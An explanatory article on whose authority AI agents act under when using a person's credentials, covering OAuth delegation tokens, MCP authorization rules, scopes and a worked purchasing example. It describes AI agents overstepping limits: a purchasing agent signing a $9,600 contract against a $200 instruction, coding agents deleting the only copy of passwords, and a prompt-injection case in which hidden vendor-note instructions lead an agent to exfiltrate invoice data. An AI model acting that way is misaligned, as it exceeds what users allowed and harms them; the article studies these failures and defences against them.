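# Whose authority an AI agent acts under when it uses a person's credentials

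## Three meanings of authority when software uses a person's login

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending, buying or deleting, to carry out a task. Many tasks, such as answering someone's email or reordering office supplies, require access to a person's accounts, and the agent usually gets in with that person's open browser session, password or key. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on whether users may hand their accounts to such software over a platform's objection, calls AI agents "account-level proxies" and describes their authority as derivative, meaning that it comes from the user's rights in the account.

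It is harder to say how much of the user's authority passes to the software. Someone who lends a neighbour a house key has given them the means to enter every room, even if the request was only to water the plants. A courier who finds the neighbour at the door may well take them for the householder and ask for a signature. The same difficulty arises when a program uses a person's login, and the party it deals with is often a program too.

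### Proving who is calling and deciding what the caller may do

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of who is sending a request or what the sender may do, such as a password, session cookie, key or token. Services use credentials for two purposes that are easy to confuse.

Authentication means proving who is making a request. NIST's *Glossary*, which the US standards agency publishes with its digital identity guidelines, defines it as a process in which a claimant proves "possession and control" of something tied to an account, such as a password, to show that they are the account's holder. A correct password shows only that whoever or whatever entered it had the password. We can infer that the account holder entered it only while nobody else has it. Once the holder gives the password to an AI agent, the system still accepts it, but a successful login no longer shows that the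 holder was the one logging in.

Authentication also happens rarely. Logging in starts a session, and the browser then sends a secret, usually in a cookie, that ties each request to the original login. During a long session, a service may ask for the password again to confirm what NIST calls the person's "continued presence". Between those checks, the service relies on the secret alone, which the browser also sends when software is controlling it.

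Authorization means deciding what the caller may do. An expense system might look up an employee's role, find the spending limit for that role and compare it with the claim. The outcome is a permission, which is what a computer system will let the holder of a credential do. Somebody wrote the rule beforehand, so the permission can depend only on facts that the rule mentions.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a third meaning to these two, auditability, which lets everyone involved verify that claims and credentials remain unaltered. But an unaltered record can still name the wrong actor, depending largely on how the AI agent got its access.

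### Five ways an AI agent comes to hold a person's access

The easiest way for an agent to use a person's login is to work in a browser where the person has already signed in. According to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for one such feature, the agent can access the same sites as the user, including those the user has signed into. Chrome marks the pages Gemini visited with an icon in the user's history, but the website can't see that history. It receives requests from the user's own browser, carrying the user's session secret.

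A website can still look for signs of software in how the visitor behaves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and ran seven AI browsing agents on it, 1,000 times each, booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum. They compared the traces with those of 56 students doing the same tasks. Technical details such as screen size and fonts helped only moderately in telling visitors apart, and three of the products looked identical on the same Mac. A classifier trained on behaviour told the seven products and the students apart almost perfectly. Several agents pasted text into a field all at once, others typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys, and in all seven the pointer jumped straight to each button without crossing the page.

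That result did not fully hold when Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task missing from its training data. Its score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, then recovered to above 0.93 once they added the technical details back in. The free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, fully blocked only one of the seven, probably because that product identifies itself. Even a perfect detector would establish only that software is operating the page, not who sent the software or what they asked for.

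A shared password leaves the service in much the same position. The user may type it into the AI agent's settings or let a password manager supply it. With the user's permission, Google's password manager signs Gemini in without disclosing the password to it. This lowers the risk of a leak, but the website still receives a correct password and starts an ordinary session. South and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of the harm that can follow. An AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's basic credentials, and the portal, treating the agent as a physician, opens all the patient records. One of them is a video assessment, which the agent cannot process because it handles only text. It produces a diagnosis anyway, with a stock caveat that the physician overlooks. The physician was entitled to see every record, and the problem arose because the portal could not identify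 what was reading them.

Programmers more often use a copied key, a long string that a program presents instead of a password. On GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, this is usually a personal access token. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token has the same capabilities as its owner, restricted by any scopes attached to it. Each scope is a label for the kinds of operation the token allows. GitHub can therefore identify the owner and enforce the limits, but it cannot tell from the token alone which program holds it. GitHub advises users to treat these tokens like passwords.

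A token the user approved gives the service more information. The user signs in, reads a screen listing the permissions an application is requesting, and agrees. The service then issues the application an access token, a time-limited credential that software presents in place of the user's password. When an application comments on GitHub this way, readers see the user's picture with the application's badge on it, and the security log lists the user as the actor but also shows that the request came through an application's token. The application can access only what both it and the user have permission to access.

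An organisation can also give the AI agent a separate account. Microsoft offers these in Entra, its identity system for businesses. The account has its own identifier and can have a recorded sponsor, a person or group accountable for the software. It can obtain a token that names the AI agent alone, or one that names a user as the subject and the AI agent as the actor. But some systems accept only ordinary user accounts, so Microsoft lets the AI agent have a second account of that kind. One of Microsoft's activity logs then records requests from that account as a user's, so an investigator has to match them against the sign-in logs to tell which came from software.

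Companies often seem to use the less informative routes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that in that survey 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for AI agents, 31% said agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity, and 68% could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. A separate survey, summarised in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Strata survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase*, found that 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords for AI agents, and only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all environments. Aembit, which commissioned the January survey, and Strata, which took part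 in the other, both sell identity software, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Impersonation and delegated access

*RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that A is acting as B's representative.

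Impersonation means acting under a person's credential so that the service identifies only that person. The term does not imply fraud, since the user may have arranged it. Delegated access means acting under a credential that names both the user and the software acting for them. Using a borrowed session, a shared password or, in most cases, a copied key is impersonation. GitHub's approved application and Microsoft's user-plus-actor token give delegated access. An AI agent whose token names only itself fits neither description, because it uses permissions the organisation gave to the software rather than any particular person's.

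Delegated access can be as broad as impersonation, so it isn't necessarily safer. Jones and colleagues point out that a system can limit impersonation by scope or time, or even to a single use. A delegation token that names both the user and the software can still give access to everything the user has. Naming the software identifies who acted, but doesn't show how much the user wanted it to do.

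Naming the agent is still very useful when something goes wrong. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that delegated access should replace impersonation because logs now often record an AI agent's request as if the user had made it. The paper acknowledges that delegation can reduce privacy, since the traceability that helps an auditor also lets services build profiles of the user across sites. Delegated access also works only on services that support it, whereas an agent can use a person's browser session on almost any website today.

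The standards are unfinished. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to handle "on behalf of" arrangements and how to tie an AI agent's actions to a human's authorization, in a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Identiverse's conference notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The draft limited the initial work to businesses and the systems they control, and left external AI agents from untrusted sources for later.

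### What the system permits, what the user allowed, what an outsider may believe

People use the word "authority" for three different things here.

A system's configuration determines what it permits. An engineer can find out whether an action is allowed by reading the rules or trying it. The answer is exact, but it doesn't cover anything the rules leave out.

Finding out what the user allowed means interpreting what the user said and did. South contrasts older software, where a click or a completed form is a clear signal of intent, with AI agents that take instructions from free-form text, forwarded emails, photographs of invoices and voice recordings, and have to work out from these how far their authority goes. That authority can be much narrower than the access the login gives. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people entitled to use a service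 should generally be free to send an AI agent in their place, but accepts that the agent can overstep. Its example is an AI agent that collects training data for its own maker while doing a task for a user. The login might give the agent access to all the pages involved, but the user never asked it to collect the data.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. A system may block an order that a user told an AI agent to place, but this does not change the fact that the user wanted it placed.

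Google warns on its help page that Gemini might complete a purchase "without your permission", and also tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases. Both statements can be true because what the user allowed is a separate question from who is responsible for the result. Neither addresses whether the shop was entitled to believe that the user had authorized the purchase.

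An outsider's reasonable beliefs about authority depend on the information the outsider received. A seller usually can't see the buyer's internal rules or an employee's conversation with a piece of software. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, which sells a system for checking authority, points out that an AI agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose, and that the other side of a deal generally has no independent way to check. ChainIT has a product to promote, but the gap is real and older than AI. In one of the paper's examples, a finance director holds a delegation that the company has since amended. In such a case, the other side's belief about the director's authority may be reasonable but wrong.

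The law calls two of these senses actual authority and apparent authority. In law, a principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone acts, and a legal agent is a person who acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Actual authority depends on what the principal communicated to the legal agent, and apparent authority depends on what the principal led an outsider to reasonably believe. Computer security borrowed the words "principal" and "agent" but uses them more loosely, so labelling a software product an "agent" does not make it a legal agent.

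### Maya's paper order

Maya's work account can approve orders up to $10,000. Company policy also forbids her to sign contracts longer than six months, but the purchasing system checks only the amount. She asks her AI assistant to reorder paper for at most $200. The assistant passes the job to an AI purchasing agent, which accepts a 12-month supply contract for $9,600.

The system was working correctly when it accepted the contract. The login was genuine, the amount of $9,600 was under $10,000, and the rule did not depend on the contract's length.

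Maya had not allowed this purchase. The price is 48 times her $200 limit. Even if "at most $200" meant $200 a month, the purchase comes to $800 a month over the year. Her request to reorder paper also did not clearly cover a year's commitment at any price.

The company's policy is a separate limit that applied regardless of what Maya typed. A six-month contract for $4,800 would have passed the system's checks and complied with the policy, but far exceeded her request. The policy would have prohibited a 12-month contract, even one that kept to her price at $180. The purchasing AI agent both exceeded her request and broke the policy, and the system didn't check for either.

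The seller saw a valid login for an account that could approve the amount. It could not see the $200 limit, the six-month rule or the hand-off from one AI agent to another. South and colleagues list three things a third party should be able to verify when software acts for someone: that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and that the agent has the permissions needed for the specific action. Maya's login gave the seller her name, but it did not show that an AI agent was placing the order or that the agent had permission to do so. If the credential had named both Maya and the software, the seller would have had a reason to ask a question, but it still could not have seen her instruction.

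Whether the company owes the $9,600, and who bears the loss if it does, depends on how much weight the law gives to the system's acceptance, Maya's words and the seller's belief, so the valid login does not settle either question.

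## How an access token records who is acting for whom

A token that can name both Maya and her assistant usually comes from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets users give software access to their accounts without sharing their passwords.

### From the request to the access token

OAuth involves four parties. The user owns the account, and the client is the application that wants to use it. The authorization server signs the user in and issues access tokens. The resource server holds the data or carries out the client's requests. This example assumes for now that Maya's assistant places the paper order without a second AI agent. The assistant is the client, her company's login system is the authorization server, and the purchasing system is the resource server.

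Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, print sample messages for each stage of the process. In Maya's case it would run like this:

1. The assistant opens the login system's page in Maya's browser. The link contains the assistant's identifier, the scopes it wants, a return address, and a hash (a one-way scrambling) of a random secret that the assistant keeps to itself.
2. Maya signs in to the login system and sees a consent screen, which names the application and lists what it wants to do. She approves.
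3. The login system sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code. The code expires quickly and works only once.
4. The assistant sends the code straight to the login system, together with the original secret. The login system hashes the secret, checks that the result matches the hash from the first step, and returns an access token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to every request it makes to the purchasing system, which checks the token and then does what the request asks or refuses.

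The browser carries the code rather than the token because other software might intercept whatever passes through it. A thief who copies the code still can't get a token without the secret, which never went through the browser.

Maya's approval can last much longer than the access token. The login system may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens without asking Maya to approve again. The assistant may therefore buy something weeks after she gave her approval.

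Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short lists of named fields with a digital signature that exposes any later change. Others are random strings, which the service has to look up through the authorization server. Either way, the authorization server determines what the record contains. An ordinary token may identify the client application as well as the user, but one client identifier can cover a whole product with thousands of users, and several AI agents may use the same application.

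### Trading one token for another

An access token is normally meant for one service, called its audience, so software that moves between services needs a way to use the token it has to get a new one. Jones and colleagues, cited earlier for distinguishing impersonation from delegation, wrote the standard for this, RFC 8693, known as token exchange.

The program making the exchange sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for. It may also send an actor token, which represents whoever will use the new token. If Maya's assistant held a token for the company's document store and needed one for the purchasing system, it would send Maya's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token.

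If the agent leaves out the actor token, the new token can identify only Maya, so delegation is impossible. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation either, because the authorization server may still issue a token that names only Maya. The agent would then be impersonating her even though it had identified itself properly.

Here is the body of an impersonation token for Maya's assistant:

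```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.company.example",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796205600
}
```

And here is a delegation token for the same job:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.company.example",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796205600,
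  "act": {
    "sub": "maya-assistant"
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the audience. "Sub" is the subject, the person the token is about. "Exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 2 December 2026. The only difference is "act", short for actor, which identifies the software now acting for Maya. An "act" field can contain another "act" field, which records an earlier actor in the chain.

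If the purchasing system logs the names it finds, the first token would leave a line like this:

```text
2026-12-02T09:14:07Z user=maya@company.example action=order.create amount=9600 result=allowed
```

The second would leave this one:

```text
2026-12-02T09:14:07Z user=maya@company.example actor=maya-assistant action=order.create amount=9600 result=allowed
```

An auditor reading the first line would conclude that Maya placed the order. The login system may well have information showing otherwise, since it handled the exchange, but Jones and colleagues don't require anyone to know that impersonation is going on. The second line identifies the assistant, and the company can also use that information to block orders before they go through. For instance, the purchasing system could refuse any order above $500 that arrives with an "act" field. It couldn't apply that rule to the first token,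 which looks the same as one Maya might use herself.

Both orders still went through. Neither token includes the $200 limit, because Maya typed it into the assistant and the login system never received it.

Three details of the standard affect how reliable such a record is. A subject token may include a "may_act" field listing who is entitled to act for the user, which the authorization server can check before issuing a new token. But the server may also accept exchanges from programs that don't identify themselves, which lets anyone who steals a token trade it for others. Jones and colleagues also treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. So if Maya cancels the assistant's access, a token it obtained earlier may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. In the standard's main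 example, the new token expires after one minute, which keeps this risk small.

The "act" field names the software that was supposed to use the token, which may not be the software that used it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that companies often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where others can copy them. If a thief used Maya's delegation token, the second log line above would look the same. The post recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key that the client holds, so a copied token is useless without the key.

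### Putting the AI agent on the consent screen

Token exchange starts from an existing subject token. Senarath and Dissanayaka, who work at the identity software company WSO2, object that the standard doesn't explain how to obtain this token and that the user can never approve a particular AI agent. Their draft adds two items to the ordinary OAuth flow to address both problems.

A "requested_actor" field in the opening request identifies the AI agent that wants to act. The authorization server can then show the user the application, the agent and the scopes on one screen, and it ties the resulting authorization code to the user, the application and the agent. When the application returns with the code, it must include an actor token proving the agent's identity. The server refuses the request if that identity doesn't match the "requested_actor" field, so an application can't get approval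 for one agent and then give the access to another.

The resulting token has the user in "sub", the AI agent in "act", the application in a separate field, and a unique identifier for the token itself. If the purchasing system logged that identifier, an investigator could match an order to the approval behind it. The names alone would not be enough if Maya had approved the same assistant several times.

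The draft's weak point is the screen, which the authorization server "may" display and which "should" identify the AI agent. In internet standards, "may" marks an option and "should" a recommendation, so a server could follow the draft fully and still issue a token naming an AI agent that the user never saw mentioned. The draft also leaves out how an AI agent gets and protects its actor token, though everything else depends on it.

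The draft is a working document, not a settled standard. Like all Internet-Drafts, it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Senarath and Dissanayaka posted the latest version, 02, in August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026 with no successor. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later draft on the same problem with contributors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, combines several OAuth extensions and includes evidence of what the user agreed to.

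In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a more ambitious credential, a delegation token that the user issues. It would identify the user and the AI system, and state what the system may do and in which contexts. It could also describe the system's limitations. In their telemedicine example, a credential recording that the software could not process video would have let the portal send the video assessment to a human for review. A user could also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service could stop an assistant from using office documents to fill in a personal form.

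This would help a receiving service more than a bare name does, since the purchasing system can learn very little about the agent from "maya-assistant". But somebody has to vouch for the description, and the agent's maker has a reason to play down the product's failings. Each service would also have to write rules that use the information. South and colleagues build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard for signing in, so services would not have to start from scratch. Their design is a research proposal, though, and a service that doesn't support it gains nothing from it.

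### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Most AI agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Software that offers a tool is called an MCP server, and the application that uses the tool on the agent's behalf is called an MCP client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

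The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authentication. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, has detailed rules based on a draft of OAuth 2.1. According to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), these rules are still optional and cover only connections over the web. An MCP server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the client should take its credentials from that computer. In practice, these are often copied keys that identify only their owner.

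Where the rules do apply, a client that calls a server without a token gets a refusal that points it to the right authorization server. The client then goes through the OAuth steps and must also state which MCP server the token is for. The server must check that any token it receives was meant for it. This check works only if the authorization server records the token's intended audience, and the MCP documentation acknowledges that not all authorization servers do.

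The ban on token passthrough addresses the same concern. Suppose Maya's assistant uses an outside firm's MCP server to place orders in her company's purchasing system. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the assistant's token to the purchasing system, even though that would be the simplest design. The server must refuse tokens meant for anyone else, and it needs a separate token from the purchasing system's own authorization server to call that system.

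The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if servers accept each other's tokens, an attacker can take a token issued for one service and use it at another. The ban on passthrough is meant to prevent this, but it also improves the record. If the outside firm's server passed Maya's token through, the purchasing system would have no sign that the server had handled it. Under the ban, the server has to get a separate token from the purchasing system's authorization server, which can put the outside server's name on it.

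The protocol doesn't specify how the authorization server works, however, so the second token might identify Maya, the outside firm's server, or both. South, in the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, described this leg as not yet fully standardised and often dependent on custom code. The July 2026 revision did little to change this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, identifies six refinements to authorization but no fundamentally new concept.

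One of the six concerns the risk that a client confuses one authorization server with another. An AI agent may deal with dozens of these servers, and a malicious one could get the client to send it a code issued by a legitimate one. If a response names the server that sent it, the client must now compare that name with the name of the server it intended to contact.

The client's identifier is less secure than it looks. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol relied on letting any program register itself with an authorization server and receive an identifier immediately, which, as South complained, produced large numbers of anonymous clients. The July 2026 version discourages this in favor of identifiers that are web addresses, where the client's maker publishes a description of it. This works well for a product with a website, but when a client runs on the user's own computer and its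 return address is just that computer, another local program can still use the client's identifier as its own. The protocol advises authorization servers to show the user an extra warning in that case.

### When the service ignores the field

Whether naming the AI agent in a token has any effect depends on the service that receives the token. By default, software that reads a JSON Web Token skips any field it doesn't recognise. Suppose Maya's company built its purchasing system before anyone there knew about the "act" field. The system would check the delegation token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry time and scope, find them all valid, and look up the spending limit for the person in "sub". It would then approve the $9,600 and write the first log line, which names only Maya. The result would be the same as if the assistant had impersonated her.

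The authorization server may not detect this either. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft published in April, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent an actor across token types, record what kind of thing the actor is, or signal support for any of this. A company could switch its login system to delegation tokens, believe it had fixed its audit trail, and discover the gap only after a disputed order.

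A service can read the information and still record something less specific. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for customers who connect AI agents to its sales and customer records through MCP, states that every action runs with the user's permissions and appears in the audit trail under the user's name. A separate log field marks traffic that came through Salesforce's MCP servers. An administrator can use this field to tell that Maya's change came through those servers and not from her keyboard, but not which of her AI agents made it, because all such traffic gets the same marker.

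Salesforce presents this as a strength. It requires a person to log in through a browser and allows no service accounts, so that every transaction leads back to a named human. This prevents cases where a log names a piece of software and nobody can find out whose it was. But the login shows only that Maya connected the AI agent, not that she asked for the particular change in the log.

### What NIST asked and what it heard

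In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public about several of these problems. Besides the questions on delegation and human authorization mentioned earlier, they asked how an AI agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action and convey the intent behind it. They also asked how to make agents log their actions and intent so that any tampering can be detected, and about non-repudiation, which means having evidence good enough that a person can't plausibly deny an act later.

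These requirements are harder to meet than including a name in a token. A valid signature on a delegation token proves only that the login system issued it, and Maya could still truthfully deny having authorized the order.

NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and is accepting more on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces the concept paper's "AI"). Fisher and Galluzzo drew the topics of their blog post from those comments and from talks with the industry. They report that companies and identity vendors agree that an AI agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. NIST considers existing standards, including OAuth, a good enough starting point for use inside a company.

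A shop has no control over what identity a customer's AI agent presents. Work on credentials that would bind an AI agent to a consumer's identity is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy. That seems right, given how little effort it takes to let an agent use a logged-in browser session.

They are also wary of asking the user before each step as a remedy. People who see too many requests start approving them without reading, much as victims of login-prompt "bombing" eventually press "allow" to make the prompts stop. A careless approval looks the same in the log as a considered one. If Maya's assistant asked her forty times a day, a record of her click on the paper contract would be weak evidence that she had agreed to a twelve-month term.

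Booth and colleagues also suggest exploring how to record the user's prompts and the other data that went into an AI agent's decision. In Maya's case, that record would contain the words "at most $200".

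## How permissions are narrowed to a task

If a person tells an agent to spend at most $200, the purchasing system can block a larger order only if it has that limit beforehand, in a form it can compare with the request. A log of the instruction would help an investigator, but only after the company had committed the money.

### What a scope can express

The scope in Maya's token is the label "orders:create". *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains what such labels leave out by splitting an operation into an operator and its operands. In "transfer $100 to Bob", the operator is the transfer, and the operands are the amount and the payee. A scope normally covers only the operator, so the bank can only ask the user to let an application make transfers in general, and a user who refuses has to give up on the task.

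A service could define narrower labels, such as one for transfers up to $500, but it would need a label for every combination of amount, payee and account that someone might want. A label written in advance also can't specify "a quarter of my balance", because nobody knows the amount until the bank looks up the balance.

Published scopes often cover more operations than a task needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the operations that each scope allows. Listing a user's Google Analytics account summaries takes a single operation. The two narrowest scopes that allow it are a read-only scope covering 73 operations and an editing scope covering 148. The read-only scope isn't clearly the better choice, because it reaches three services and the editing scope only two, and each allows operations that the other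 doesn't.

Xu generated tasks from the tables' own groupings and found that 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% of the Microsoft tasks had no single smallest grant. These figures describe the catalogues rather than everyday use, because the tasks are not a sample of what AI agents do. The Model Context Protocol's advice is to start with minimal scopes and request more when needed, but a task may have several minimal choices with different risks.

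Some applications request more permissions than they need. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues that found 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web asked for unnecessary scopes. That figure covers web applications in general, not AI agents.

### Narrowing the token itself

A token's audience limits which services it works with. According to the summary of the standards in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), a client can use a "resource indicator" to name the service it wants to call, and the authorization server can then restrict the token to that service. If Maya's assistant had a token restricted to the purchasing service, it could not use that token to read the payroll.

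Giving a token a short lifetime limits how long it stays useful if it is stolen or forgotten. This does little to prevent mistakes, since the assistant needs only a moment to accept a 12-month contract.

Binding a token to the holder's key protects against theft of the token, but Blackburn and colleagues point out that malicious code running inside the legitimate software can still use the key. Key binding also doesn't help when the rightful holder misunderstands the request.

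None of these limits concerns the amount or the payee. RFC 9396, a standard called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client ask for permission in structured fields that can include an amount, a payee or a particular file. The service defines the fields for each type of request. If Maya's company had defined a type for purchases, her assistant could ask for this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
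    {
      "type": "purchase_order",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "seller": "Northside Paper",
      "item": "A4-white",
      "max_total": "200.00",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max_orders": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The consent screen could show Maya these details, and the purchasing system could compare the order with them. The company would have to write the screen and the checks. The last field is easy to forget, but without it or a running total, the assistant could place 48 orders of $200 each and spend the same $9,600.

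Sharma and colleagues object that RFC 9396 still requires a separate authorization for each call, which again means asking the user to confirm every step. This objection is strong for long tasks in which later amounts depend on earlier results, but it matters less for a single purchase with a known spending limit, which Maya can approve once.

### The overlap rule

A token is only one of the limits on what the assistant can do. Let U be the operations that the purchasing system permits Maya, A the operations that the company permits the assistant, and T the operations that this token allows. The effective permission, E, is the overlap of the three:

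```text
E = U ∩ A ∩ T
```

An operation goes through only if it belongs to all three sets. Blackburn and colleagues apply the same rule to a longer list of constraints, including budget, time and jurisdiction, and stress that effective authority is "never their union".

Suppose the company lets the assistant create orders of any size but not cancel them. A broad "orders" scope covers both creating and cancelling, while the narrow token contains the details above. Here are six things the assistant might try:

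| Operation | Maya (U) | Assistant (A) | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: $180 of paper from Northside, delivered once | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q: the same paper on a 12-month contract, $180 in total | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| r: a 12-month paper contract for $9,600 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| s: a $1,500 laptop | yes | yes | yes | no |
| t: cancelling an existing order | yes | no | yes | no |
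| u: $12,000 of furniture | no | yes | yes | no |

Maya's column shows what the system permits. The system checks only the amount, so it permits both 12-month contracts even though company policy forbids them.

```text
Broad token:   E = {p, q, r, s}
Narrow token:  E = {p, q}
```

With the broad token, the assistant can sign the $9,600 contract or buy a laptop that nobody mentioned, while the narrow token blocks both. If the system used the union of the sets, the assistant could also order the furniture, which Maya could not approve.

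The purchasing system can apply the full rule only if it can identify the assistant. If the token names only Maya, the system cannot look up A, and the effective permission grows to U ∩ T. If the assistant works through Maya's browser session, there is also no separate token to limit it, so it can do everything in U.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, note that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. They argue that a service should check every action against the AI agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment. If the company lowers Maya's limit from $200 to $100 at noon, a token issued that morning still contains the old limit. The system will refuse a $180 order only if it looks up her limit again.

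### When an allowed operation defeats the purpose

The narrow token still permits operation q because the contract is with the right seller, for the right item, at less than $200. But Maya asked for more paper, not a year's commitment. If the company added a field for contract length, the assistant could still order paper that arrives in three months. A permission describes operations rather than the purpose of an instruction, and people rarely list everything that would defeat their purpose. A later section on actual authority covers how far the law reads unstated limits into an instruction.

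The purpose may also depend on events the service never sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the filename looks ordinary. A reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

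Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources an AI agent used to make each file. In their tests, it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of harmful effects that one AI agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor needs access to every step, but a purchasing system receives only the order.

AI agents also overstep without an attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products about 7,500 times on harmless tasks in 500 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords, which their file permissions allowed. In paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in none of its runs when the prompt spelled out the limits and in 17.1% when it didn't.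 But most users won't think to tell the agent to keep the passwords.

*SNARE* (2026), a second test of coding products, reports overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. Both tests used scenarios designed to bring out this behaviour, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

### Turning plain language into rules

South and colleagues propose letting users state limits in ordinary language and having a language model translate them into rules that conventional software can enforce. Their example has three steps:

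1. The user writes that the AI agent may read and change the directories about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of the financial folders.
2. The model finds the actual folders and writes a policy that lists the projectAlpha ones and blocks "financials2023".
3. The user reads the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

From then on, enforcement doesn't depend on a language model, so the file system blocks access to the folder even if someone tricks the AI agent.

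South and colleagues would mainly limit which resources an AI agent can access, such as files and databases, because software can list resources, whereas tasks are open-ended. Ibrahim and Li also consider this more practical than listing every action an agent might take. The approach works well for folders but is less useful to Maya, because her assistant needs access to the purchasing system and her limits concern what it does there.

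The translation can fail because terms like "sensitive data" and "private emails" mean different things in different settings, and the model may pick the wrong meaning. The user may miss the mistake, especially in a long policy. An attacker who can get text in front of the model may get it to write a broader rule than the user wanted. Rules also go out of date. For example, a rule that blocks "financials2023" by name won't block the 2024 folder.

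Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured errors in a similar kind of translation. A language model read descriptions of software tools and labelled what each could do, such as spend, send or delete, so that a user's "never" rule would apply to the right ones. The model's labels exactly matched those of human annotators for 69% of the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary set might give better results. A simpler method, which sorted tools into broad read, write and admin scopes as OAuth services often do, exactly matched the annotators for only 16.7% of all 120 tools.

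In Sharma and colleagues' system, each service receives the user's request and translates it into the calls it should expect. If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Chase expects one transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance. Citi signs the balance it reports so the AI agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but refers a payment of $101 back to the user.

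In tests, this system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an amount, switched a tool or skipped a condition. The design assumes that the request is unambiguous and that each service runs a language model that can translate it correctly. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which is reasonable because a scope would be too broad even for a clear request. But the $200 in Maya's message could be a total or a monthly figure, and a service that chose the wrong reading would enforce it just as strictly.

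### Checking a company's limits before each payment

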